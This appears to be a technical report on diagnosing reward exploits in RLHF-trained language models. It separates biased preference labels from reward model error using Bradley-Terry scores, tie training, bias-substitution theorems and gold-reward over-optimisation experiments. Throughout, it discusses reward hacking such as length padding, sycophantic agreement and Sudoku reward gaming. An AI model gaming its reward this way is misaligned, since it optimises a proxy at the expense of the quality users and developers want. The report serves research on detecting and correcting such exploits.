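# Experiments that tell whether a reward exploit comes from biased preference data or from reward model error

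## The two causes of a reward exploit and how they are defined

Developers of language models usually finish training with a stage that relies on human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then makes responses like the marked ones more frequent. After RLHF, models often write longer responses or agree with users who are wrong, whether or not this helps anyone. Such a behaviour is a reward exploit because it raises the reward used in training without raising the quality that the reward was meant to measure.

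A reward exploit has two possible causes. The people who compared the responses may have favoured the behaviour, so that training reproduced their preference. Or they may have been indifferent to it, and the error arose when the reward model turned their choices into a score. A chatbot that pads its answers looks the same in either case, so telling the causes apart requires defining each in terms of how preference training works.

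### From labelled pairs to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the process statistically, using a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check the latest sources, and the user prefers that answer. This gives one labelled pair, in which neither response has a quality score. The label does not record whether the user preferred the second answer because it was correct, longer or cautious.

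The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The gap equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(p / (1 − p)). A reward model is a neural network that outputs such a score, usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Only gaps between responses to the same prompt matter, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction.

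The language model under training is the policy, written π, a distribution over responses to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

expected r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt and y the response. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference, π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage, and τ sets the price of moving. The score r is a proxy reward, a learned stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality that developers want and usually cannot observe. The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

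π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / τ)

Training thus multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When τ is small, a modest mistake in the score causes a large change in behaviour.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy for the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for r gives τ · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put the scaled log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy to the labelled pairs. The scaled log-ratio is then the policy's implicit reward, and what follows about learned scores applies to it too.

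### Splitting the error of a learned score

Liu and colleagues write the true utility of a response as its learned reward plus a single error term. Separating the two causes takes a third quantity between them, the label-implied score. This is the score with which the Bradley-Terry formula reproduces the rates at which labellers choose one response over another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same rates, which they treat as probabilities in the whole population of labellers. With this quantity in hand, the error splits exactly:

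learned − true = (label-implied − true) + (learned − label-implied)

This report defines two causes of a reward exploit. The first is dataset bias, a preference in the labels for something that does not increase the true reward. The second is reward model error, the part of the wrong score that the labels do not explain. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so each quantity in these definitions is a difference between two responses to the same prompt, measured in log-odds.

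Suppose that length has no value, so the true gap between a long and a short answer of equal content is 0. Labellers who see such pairs choose the longer answer 60% of the time, which is a log-odds gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. A reward model trained on their choices scores the longer answer 1.5 higher, which implies that labellers would pick it 82% of the time. Dataset bias then accounts for 0.405 of the 1.5, or 27%, and reward model error for the remaining 1.095, or 73%. If a policy starts out writing long and short answers equally often and τ is 0.5, training on the label-implied gap would raise the share of long answers to 69%, while training on the learned gap would raise it to 95%.

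These shares depend on the log-odds scale. In percentage points, the steps from 50 to 60 and from 60 to 82 would give 31% and 69%. If the reward model learns less of the skew than the labels contain, the two terms have opposite signs and can't be read as shares. The split also only divides up the measured gap and does not predict what would happen under other labels. If the labellers had been indifferent to length, the reward model might have learned no length gap, and relabelling would then remove the full 1.5 even though dataset bias "accounts for" only 27% of it. Most of the gap might instead remain, and only an experiment can show which would happen.

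An exploit is inherited if it earns reward because the labels favoured it, and discovered if the labels did not favour it and the policy found it by optimising against the reward model. Padding in the example is inherited because the labels favoured it, though most of its size comes from the reward model.

### The forms of reward model error

Reward model error does occur in practice, as a simple comparison shows. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models trained on different base models with identical data and settings, which ended up with systematically different value biases. One set of labels implies one set of scores, so at least one of the models must depart from it. (The inheritance in the title runs from the base model. In the terms used here, a bias of this origin is an error.)

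The length example is a case of amplification, in which the reward model exaggerates a preference that labellers do have. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets in which the longer response won between 56% and 63% of pairs. They found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and score among responses to the same prompt. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) interpret this as a mild imbalance that the reward models turned into a strong one. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't measure the size of the score gap. A reward model that had learned only the accurate score gap of 0.405 for length would show a correlation close to 1, because nothing else would affect its score. The training records in *A Long Way to Go* suggest that something like this played a part. The score gap stayed near zero on most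 training pairs, and the confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to follow length.

Showing that a reward model amplifies labellers' preference for longer responses would require comparing how often the model and the labellers pick the longer response on the same pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), for instance, reports that models chose structured responses 89.5% of the time, but that figure alone is not enough to tell how much of the preference came from people.

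Confounding is harder to spot because labellers need not care about the feature. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example that if confident answers also tend to be correct, the reward model will learn that sounding confident is good. Confidence is then a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label without contributing to quality.

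Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give this a mathematical form. They assume that changing a spurious feature while holding quality fixed never changes a labeller's choice. They then study DPO on a simplified policy whose score is a weighted sum of features. Let μ be the average feature difference between preferred and rejected responses, and Σ the matrix of average products of those differences. For small score gaps, training settles on weights θ, measured from the reference policy, that satisfy

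Σθ = (2/β) μ

where β plays the part of τ. Spurious features can get weight in two ways. Preferred responses may simply have more of the feature on average, or differences in the feature may go together with differences in quality, so that weight meant for quality leaks across. More pairs from the same source only estimate μ and Σ more precisely, and the weights stay where they are.

The theorem holds "generically", and one important exception occurs when labellers choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula prescribes, based on features that the model measures without error. The two contributions then cancel, and the spurious weight is zero. Confounding therefore requires some departure from these conditions. For example, the model may measure quality imperfectly, so that length still carries information about quality. Real reward models surely do measure quality imperfectly, but the theorem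 cannot be used to determine how imperfectly.

Confounding also means that a raw win rate does not measure dataset bias. Longer answers may win 60% of pairs because they are often better, while labellers choose at random between two equally good answers. The first term of the split is then zero, and the entire 1.5 in the example is reward model error. The example avoided this problem by assuming equal content. Real measurements need pairs of responses that match in quality and differ in spurious features, so that any score gap between them is spurious. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calls these pairs ties. Showing the same ties to labellers and to the reward model would give both terms, provided that someone can verify that the responses are equally good.

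In extrapolation, the last form, the reward model scores responses unlike any in its data. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, isolated it with Sudoku, where a program can check the true reward. They trained a classifier on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all ending in the digit 1, and used its output as the reward for a model that completes grids. The classifier accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. Although every label was correct, the trained generator earned a reward above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. The same group also saw extrapolation in summarisation. The shortest summary in their labelled data had 7 tokens (words or pieces of words), but after training against a faithfulness classifier, more than 90% of the generated summaries had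 two tokens or fewer.

In another of their Sudoku runs, the fault was in the labels. They marked 500 invalid grids as valid in a training set of a million examples. All 500 ended in 7, and they let no other example end in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out examples, yet it accepted all 1,000 sampled invalid grids ending in 7. Eventually, around 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. The cause here was dataset bias, while in the previous run it was extrapolation, but the symptoms were nearly identical, with a reward above 0.8 and mostly wrong output. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem in either run.

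Pang and colleagues sort reward gaming into annotation errors, naturally occurring correlations and gaps in coverage, which is close to the two-part division used here. The main difference is that they include the tastes of an unrepresentative group of annotators under naturally occurring correlations, while here those tastes count as dataset bias.

### Responses far from the data

One can estimate the label-implied score by counting labellers' choices when responses are close to the preference data. Responses far from the data have no choices to count, so their score can only mean what labellers would say if asked. Optimisation moves the policy towards such responses, so the definition is weakest where exploits tend to appear.

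Suppose that the policy in the length example starts to write answers ten times longer than any in the dataset, that the reward model gives them a lead of 3 over short answers, and that the extra length is still worth nothing. If labellers who saw these answers would choose them 90% of the time, the label-implied gap is 2.197, and dataset bias accounts for 73% of the lead. If they would choose them only 20% of the time, the label-implied gap is −1.386. The labellers would then have opposed the exploit, and reward model error is 4.386, more than the whole lead. The dataset, the reward model and the policy are the same in both cases, which differ only in how labellers would judge answers that nobody has asked them to compare.

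The case is mixed in a second way. The reward model probably scores the very long answers highly because it extends a trend in the data, and that trend came partly from the labellers' own 60% preference. Without that preference, there might have been no trend to extend. Asking labellers about the new answers determines the split between the two causes, but it doesn't show where the trend came from. Testing that would require changing the original labels and training again.

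### What each cause calls for

If labellers favour the behaviour, developers can fix the labels by giving clearer instructions, using different labellers or correcting pairs. A larger reward model would only fit the same preference more closely. If labellers are indifferent, asking them again returns the same labels. Developers can instead collect labels on kinds of response that the data lacks, build a better reward model, or optimise less, with a higher τ or an earlier stop. Pang and colleagues consider repeated labelling of the policy's latest outputs effective as long as the budget allows it. Fixing the wrong cause can also shift the problem. The full title of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) refers to single-axis mitigations that "redirect optimization pressure".

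Correcting confounding requires particular kinds of data, such as ties. *Tie Training Can Make DPO RLHF Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a plain-language account of the theorem on spurious weights, describes a small neural network that was trained with DPO and tested on cases where the spurious correlation was reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties with random labels made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs.

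A successful remedy does not always reveal the cause. Less optimisation reduces both inherited and discovered exploits, and changing the data can fix errors that are not in the labels. Wang and colleagues kept every label in a preference dataset and changed only how much each pair counted in training. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on benchmark items where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. They attribute the original defect to the training distribution and the learning process together, and the success of reweighting cannot show how much each contributed.

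## What theory says about telling the causes apart

Preference training learns a score from labels, then uses the score to train behaviour. Mathematical results about both steps show which measurements give evidence about the cause of an exploit. Most of these results assume ideal training, which reduces each step to a formula.

### From a score to a behaviour

Shapira and colleagues first hold the learned reward fixed and work out how training against it changes the rate of a behaviour. Let g equal 1 if a response shows the behaviour, for example agreement with a user's false belief, and 0 if it does not. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/τ), so the rate of the behaviour after training is

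E*[g] = E_ref[g · e^(r/τ)] / Z, where Z = E_ref[e^(r/τ)]

Here E* and E_ref are averages over the responses of the trained and the starting policy to one prompt. Subtracting the starting rate, written as E_ref[g] · Z / Z, gives

E*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, e^(r/τ)) / Z

Training therefore raises a behaviour exactly when, among the starting policy's own responses, the behaviour goes together with a high exponentiated reward.

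Let p be the share of starting responses that show the behaviour, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/τ) among responses with and without it. The covariance is then p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), and the behaviour becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀. The same algebra gives a simple rule for the odds:

new odds = old odds · m₁ / m₀

In the padding example, the long answer scored 1.5 higher and τ was 0.5. The ratio is e^3, or about 20, which turns even odds into the 95% given earlier.

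If τ is large compared with the scores, training is weak and e^(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ. The change in the rate is then approximately p(1 − p)/τ times the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of responses with the behaviour minus the average reward of those without it. Under stronger training, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, and a few of them can reverse the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. For a numerical example, suppose that honest answers all score 1, while flattering answers score 0 except for one in a hundred, which scores 5. The mean reward gap for flattery is −0.95. If honest and flattering answers start out equally common, training with τ = 2 lowers the share of flattery to 40%, but training with τ = 0.5 raises it to 97%.

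Strong optimisation can select responses so rare that the labels provide little information about them. An exploit that appears only under strong optimisation, and in the opposite direction to the mean gap, therefore makes reward model error more likely. This isn't proof, because labellers might strongly prefer a kind of flattering answer that occurs only once in a hundred responses.

The formula also limits what training can discover. A response with zero probability under the starting policy keeps zero probability, so in this theory a discovered exploit is something the starting policy already does, however seldom. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses needs a ratio m₁/m₀ of about a million to reach half of all responses. If all responses with the behaviour have the same lead over the rest, that lead must be 13.8τ. At τ = 0.5 this is 6.9, a gap that labellers would produce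 only by choosing the behaviour 99.9% of the time. At τ = 0.05 a lead of 0.69 is enough, and a two-to-one preference among labellers would produce it. A steep rise in a rare behaviour is therefore no sign in itself that the reward model went wrong. (Real training must also sample the behaviour before it can reinforce it, which the formula ignores.)

### From labels to a score

The next step back is to ask when labels produce a mean reward gap. For a given prompt, draw one response with the behaviour and one without it from the starting policy, and let P be the probability that labellers choose the one with the behaviour. The labeller-bias statistic of Shapira and colleagues is

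B = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over such mixed pairs

B is the label-implied gap from the previous section, averaged over the starting policy's responses. If one score per response can reproduce all the labellers' choice rates through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, it minimises its expected loss by matching the labellers' rate on every pair. Each learned score gap then equals the log-odds of the labellers' choice, and the mean reward gap equals B. Under weak training, the behaviour's frequency changes by about p(1 − p)B/τ.

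B can have the opposite sign from the one a win rate suggests. Suppose labellers prefer 90% of agreeing answers to a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons, but B is −0.09 because a few heavy losses outweigh many narrow wins. A developer who reports only that labellers "usually prefer" a behaviour has therefore not shown that the labels reward it.

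When the behaviour is agreement with a false belief, the correction is the better answer, so the true gap is negative. A positive B then shows for certain that the dataset is biased, and it understates the bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves, not from a failure of reward modelling. The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion, because it assumes a reward model that fits the population perfectly and therefore has no error. Their experiments add a user's mistaken belief to prompts and measure the gaps of existing reward models, not B.

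Their result for imperfect reward models is more useful for attribution. Let ε be the average difference between the labellers' and the reward model's choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

The proof also works in the other direction and doesn't depend on how the reward model was trained, so it caps the average error of any reward model whose misfit can be measured. With δ = 0.1 and a misfit of one percentage point, the cap is 0.11. If labellers' taste for length gives B = 0.405, the learned gap must then lie between 0.29 and 0.52, and the labels explain most of it. With a misfit of five points, the cap is 0.56, which is larger than B, so the learned gap could have either sign. Pairs on which labellers nearly all agree also loosen the bound, because they force δ towards zero.

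Sometimes no single score can reproduce the labellers' choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses, two that agree with the user and two that correct the user. B is 0.32, in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores have a mean gap of −0.07, against it. In the example, majorities prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Pooling labellers with different tastes can create such circles. The mismatch counts as reward model error, but even unlimited data and a network of any size would not remove it, because it comes from the Bradley-Terry formula.

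The theory also suggests an experiment on the labels. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because a labeller who shares a mistake in the prompt will favour answers that repeat it. Developers could have the same pairs labelled by the people who wrote the prompts and by other people, then compare B between the two groups. This comparison involves no reward model, and a difference would show that part of the bias depends on who does the labelling.

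### Weight on a feature that labellers ignore

Biased labels are only one route to a biased score. Confounding is another, and the condition that Moya and colleagues derived for it, Σθ = (2/β)μ, also underlies the later *Selective Tie Learning*. It is easiest to read with one quality feature and one spurious feature, say length. Let μ_q and μ_s be the average differences in quality and length between preferred and rejected responses. Let a and b be the average squares of those differences, and k the average of their product. The weight on length is then

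θ_s = (2/β) · (a·μ_s − k·μ_q) / (ab − k²)

The term with μ_s is the mean-bias channel, which operates when preferred responses are longer on average. The term with k is the correlation-leakage channel, which operates when differences in length accompany differences in quality. Dividing the numerator by a gives μ_s − (k/a)μ_q, the length advantage of preferred responses minus the advantage that their higher quality would predict, so length gets weight only for the part of the advantage that quality does not explain.

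If better answers tend to be longer, the two channels have opposite effects, so removing only one can backfire. Suppose developers balance a dataset so that preferred and rejected responses are equally long, without otherwise changing the averages. This removes the mean-bias term but not the leakage term, so the model learns to penalise length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which adds pairs with the opposite style bias, acknowledges that cancelling the mean bias leaves the leakage in place.

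An unexplained length advantage still has two possible causes. Suppose that differences in quality and length are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Labellers care only about quality, but the model measures quality with a random error of variance 0.5. When score gaps are small, training gives length one third of the weight that it gives measured quality. Now suppose instead that the model's measurements are exact and that labellers value length a third as much as quality. If the measured values have the same variances and correlation as in the first case, and preferences have the right overall strength, then the measurements and labels have the same joint distribution in both cases. Training therefore produces the same weights, and more data of the same kind could not show whether they come from reward model error, as in the first case, or dataset bias, as in the second.

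Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data and choosing the winner of each at random. A tie has no difference in quality, so it adds nothing to k. Because the winners are random, ties also add nothing to the average advantage in length. They add only to b, the spread of length differences, so in effect the formula's numerator stays the same while its denominator grows. This shrinks the contributions of both channels by the same factor. If the dataset with the noisy quality measure gets one tie for every ordinary pair, with length differences of variance 1, the weight on length falls from a third to a seventh of the weight on quality. The weight on length does not reach zero because random ties leave the bias of the original pairs in place, as *Style-Debiased DPO* points out.

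Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and building age only correlated with quality in training. Ordinary DPO reached 92% accuracy on similar pairs but 64% on pairs with those correlations reversed. With ties, accuracy was again 92% on similar pairs and rose to 87% on the reversed ones. Because the labels were designed not to depend on lobby size, the reliance on such features was reward model error.

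In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues also use ties to measure a model's reliance on spurious features, by averaging the squared score gap on held-out ties. That average combines the effects of both causes, so telling them apart still requires a comparison with real labellers' choices on the same ties. Training on a tie has no effect if the policy is already indifferent between the two options, and training on some ties increases the reliance. In the hotel task, training on 500 ties with large score gaps gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. If adding ties changes little, the reason may be which ties the developers chose.

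The approach depends on knowing which responses are equally good. Pairing responses by the model's noisy measure of quality would fail, because the longer response in such a pair is on average slightly better. Labellers who care only about quality would prefer it, and their preference would look like dataset bias. A reply in the discussion of *Tie Training Can Make DPO RLHF Trained AIs Generalize Better* concedes the general point that tie training cannot go beyond the best available judgement of quality.

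### Why a fixed test set cannot show what a correction did

Developers often test a correction on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses for examining the reward model. But the policy produces its own responses, which form the policy-induced distribution. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues prove that the difference between these distributions can completely hide the outcome of the correction.

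One analysis compares a policy trained on the original reward with one trained after a correction that reduces the reward model's reliance on one spurious feature. It classifies the outcome by the change in true reward and by any shift in other spurious features.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
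| Stays the same | No effect ("silent non-op") | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

A further label, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers corrections whose outcome depends on which audit distribution the developers used to design them.

According to the theorem, no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true reward of every audited response. The proof uses four starting policies with the same audit data, true reward, reward model and correction. Every audit score is therefore the same for all four, but training leads to a different outcome from each.

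A simplified version of the construction needs three features: length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy has value, and the learned reward is a weighted sum of the three. If the starting policy's features have a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix S, training on reward weights c moves their averages to Sc/τ. A correction that lowers the weight on length by 1 therefore changes the average of any other feature by minus its covariance with length, divided by τ. With τ = 1, the correction raises average accuracy by 0.3 if accuracy has a covariance of −0.3 with length, and lowers it by 0.3 if the covariance is +0.3. It raises average confidence by 0.3 if confidence has a covariance of −0.3 with length, and leaves it unchanged if the covariance is zero. Combining the two cases for accuracy with the two for confidence gives the four outcomes. The outcome depends on how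 features vary together in the starting policy's responses, and a fixed audit set drawn from elsewhere contains no information about that.

The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues shows that the impossibility does not hold when the audited responses come from the starting policy itself. Anyone who knows τ can then weight those responses by e^(r/τ), prompt by prompt, and calculate what the trained policy will do. In theory this works for any amount of optimisation, but when optimisation is strong, the result depends mostly on a few high-scoring responses that the audit may not include.

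Ranking tests also cannot detect errors in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving τ. A reward model that exaggerates all of its labellers' preferences by the same factor would therefore rank responses exactly as they do but cause much larger changes in behaviour. This error does not show up in accuracy figures or in best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

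Lamparth and colleagues also prove a positive result: measuring the true reward and all the spurious features on the responses of both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is demanding in practice because developers need a stand-in for the true reward and a list of the features that might shift. In the paper's experiment, a length penalty made a model overconfident, which someone tracking only length would have missed. A shift in any other unlisted feature could be missed in the same way. None of the 30 published works on mitigation that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to certify a success.

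### Whether the result applies to causes

The theorem describes how a correction changes a policy, so it does not directly apply to finding where a wrong score came from. If an audit records the labellers' choice rates along with the learned scores and the true rewards, subtraction splits the error on those responses into the part from biased preference data and the part from reward model error. The theorem's audit scores do not include choice rates, so even this simple split is impossible with them alone.

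Something similar to the theorem does hold for responses outside the audit. In the earlier example of answers ten times longer than any in the dataset, the cause depended on how labellers would judge answers they had never been shown, and no score computed on the audited pairs can show that.

The positive result does not extend to telling causes apart. Labels affect the policy only through the learned reward, so if biased labels and a reward model error would each produce the same reward function, the trained policies would be identical. They would have the same true reward and the same features, so tracking more features would not help. A successful correction to the reward does not reveal the cause either. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing a behaviour, which is τ · ln(m₁/m₀) when that quantity is positive. In the padding example, the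 penalty equals 1.5, the whole learned gap, although the labels account for only 0.405 of it. The penalty would work equally well if the labels accounted for all of the gap or none of it.

Attribution also requires labels on the policy's own responses. With choice rates from the policy-induced distribution, one can calculate B for the responses that show the exploit and compare it with the learned gap on the same pairs.

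### Many rewards fit the same comparisons

Even unlimited comparisons do not fully determine the reward, a problem known as partial identifiability. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the policy.

Gaps in the comparisons are a bigger problem. If labellers compare long answers only with long ones and short answers only with short ones, a reward model can add any constant to the scores of all long answers and fit the labels equally well. But the constant changes the policy. With τ = 0.5, a constant of 1.5 multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 20. The labels don't determine the constant, so it must come from elsewhere, such as the base model or the details of training. This may partly explain why reward models trained on identical data can have different value biases. Comparing long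 answers with short ones would close the gap.

Collecting more comparisons does not resolve a different ambiguity. If labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, length may be worth 0.405 to them, or it may be worthless and the labellers biased. The choice rates are the same in both cases. Preferences can also differ between groups of labellers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a comparison of two human preference datasets by Findeis and colleagues, who tested the rule of preferring neutrality over information. The rule matched 58.0% of the relevant labels in PRISM but only 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between models. A model that withholds information to stay neutral would therefore agree with most of the relevant labels only in PRISM. Neither figure shows whether neutrality makes an answer better. Comparisons can show what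 labellers favour, but calling that preference a bias requires a standard of quality from outside the labels, such as a program that checks answers.

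## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Human judgements could provide a measure of quality separate from the preference labels, but tracking a policy through training would require a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the labellers with a large reward model. Its score, the gold reward, counts as the true reward within the experiment. Researchers can therefore measure the quality of any response, including kinds that nobody has compared.

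### The original design

Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models and the prompts of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Their experiment had five steps:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, as the gold model.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt. The gold model scored both, and the response with the higher score always won the label. This gave 100,000 labelled pairs, a tenth of them reserved for testing.
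3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. The smaller models were the proxies.
4. They optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.
5. They scored the resulting responses with both reward models and plotted the two scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

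They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold score to a variance of 1. For best-of-n selection, they calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar improvement, so KL divergence is suitable for comparing runs of the same method but not for comparing the two methods.

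With either method, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The stage after the peak is over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with two formulas:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d)

They found both formulas by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably fails near that point. Later work found a similar rise and fall for DPO-type methods.

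### Reading the curve

In the formula for reinforcement learning, α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β how strongly the curve bends down. The slope is α − β · log d − β, which is zero at the peak, so

log d = α/β − 1, and the gold score at the peak is β · d

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, where log d = 1.5, so d = 4.48 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. If training continues, the gold score falls back to its starting value of 0 at about 148 nats.

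In the reinforcement learning runs, a single α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the gold score's peak from a KL divergence of 20 nats to 106 nats and raises it from 1.79 to 3.09. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the final gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

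More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data raised the gold score considerably, but going through the same data four times instead of once did not change it, so the proxies had lacked information rather than training steps.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one after repeating the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that could be reached with each proxy. This score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% when the data increases 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost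 equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slow pace. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow grows only with log M.

### Why the design isolates reward model error

The labels come from the gold model, so they have no bias relative to the gold reward. Any behaviour that raises the proxy score without raising the gold score is therefore a discovered exploit. The falling gold curves show that reward model error is enough to cause over-optimisation, even when the labels contain no mistakes.

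Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the gap. These labels show which response is better but not by how much. A choice rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the numerical split of a score gap into dataset bias and reward model error is undefined. Aouad and colleagues also ran a version in which they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability for the two gold scores. In that version, the gap implied by the labels equals the gold gap exactly, so dataset bias is zero in size as well as direction. Although 33.6% of the labels differed from those in the version without randomness, the peak gold score showed the same slow growth with M.

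The shape of the curve gives some information about the kind of error. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, and the gold gain is this share of the proxy gain:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the proxy gain is real. The gold score would still rise with the proxy score, so independent noise of this kind cannot explain a fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. They associate noise with α and extrapolation with β. This is a plausible reading of the curve, but they did not measure either error separately.

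### Random noise and systematic bias

Real labellers make mistakes and disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that annotators typically agree 60% to 75% of the time. To imitate this disagreement, they rebuilt the gold design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels at random. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. The direction of such labelling errors determines whether they bring dataset bias back into the experiment.

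Suppose that the gold model's scores don't depend on length, so the longer response wins half of the pairs. Flipping 25% of the labels at random turns as many wins into losses as losses into wins, so the longer response still wins half. Suppose instead that in 20% of the pairs, the longer response is labeled as preferred regardless of the gold scores. It then wins 60% of all pairs, which corresponds to the log-odds gap of 0.405 in the padding example. Only 10% of the labels are wrong, because the longer response would have won half of the affected pairs anyway, but these errors create a bias because they all favor the longer response.

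Random flips make labellers' real preferences weaker in the data. If a better response would win 90% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels reduces this to 70% and the log-odds gap from 2.20 to 0.85. The better response still wins more often as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. An exploit that appears after random flipping is therefore still reward model error, while one that appears after a systematic skew may be inherited from the preference data.

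Reward models tolerate random label errors well on fixed tests. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the average score on the benchmark RewardBench was 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. It dropped to about chance level, 0.532, only when all labels were random. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that flipping labels hardly changed accuracy over a wide range of flip rates but did change the reward model's confidence.

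A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set may not show how label noise affects a policy optimised against that model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for methods that learn from human feedback, compared three sources of labels. Policies over-optimised when the labels came from people or from a pool of 13 simulated annotators with added random flips. They did not over-optimise when the labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people more often but varied much less between repeated judgements. Over-optimisation was strongest when the pool and the flips were combined, and the flips alone also seemed to produce it. Random label noise can therefore make reward model error worse without biasing the dataset.

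Systematic errors are harder for a reward model to average out than random ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that many raters may be in the same condition, and that if this condition pushes their choices in a consistent direction, the reward model will probably learn the shift as if it were a real preference.

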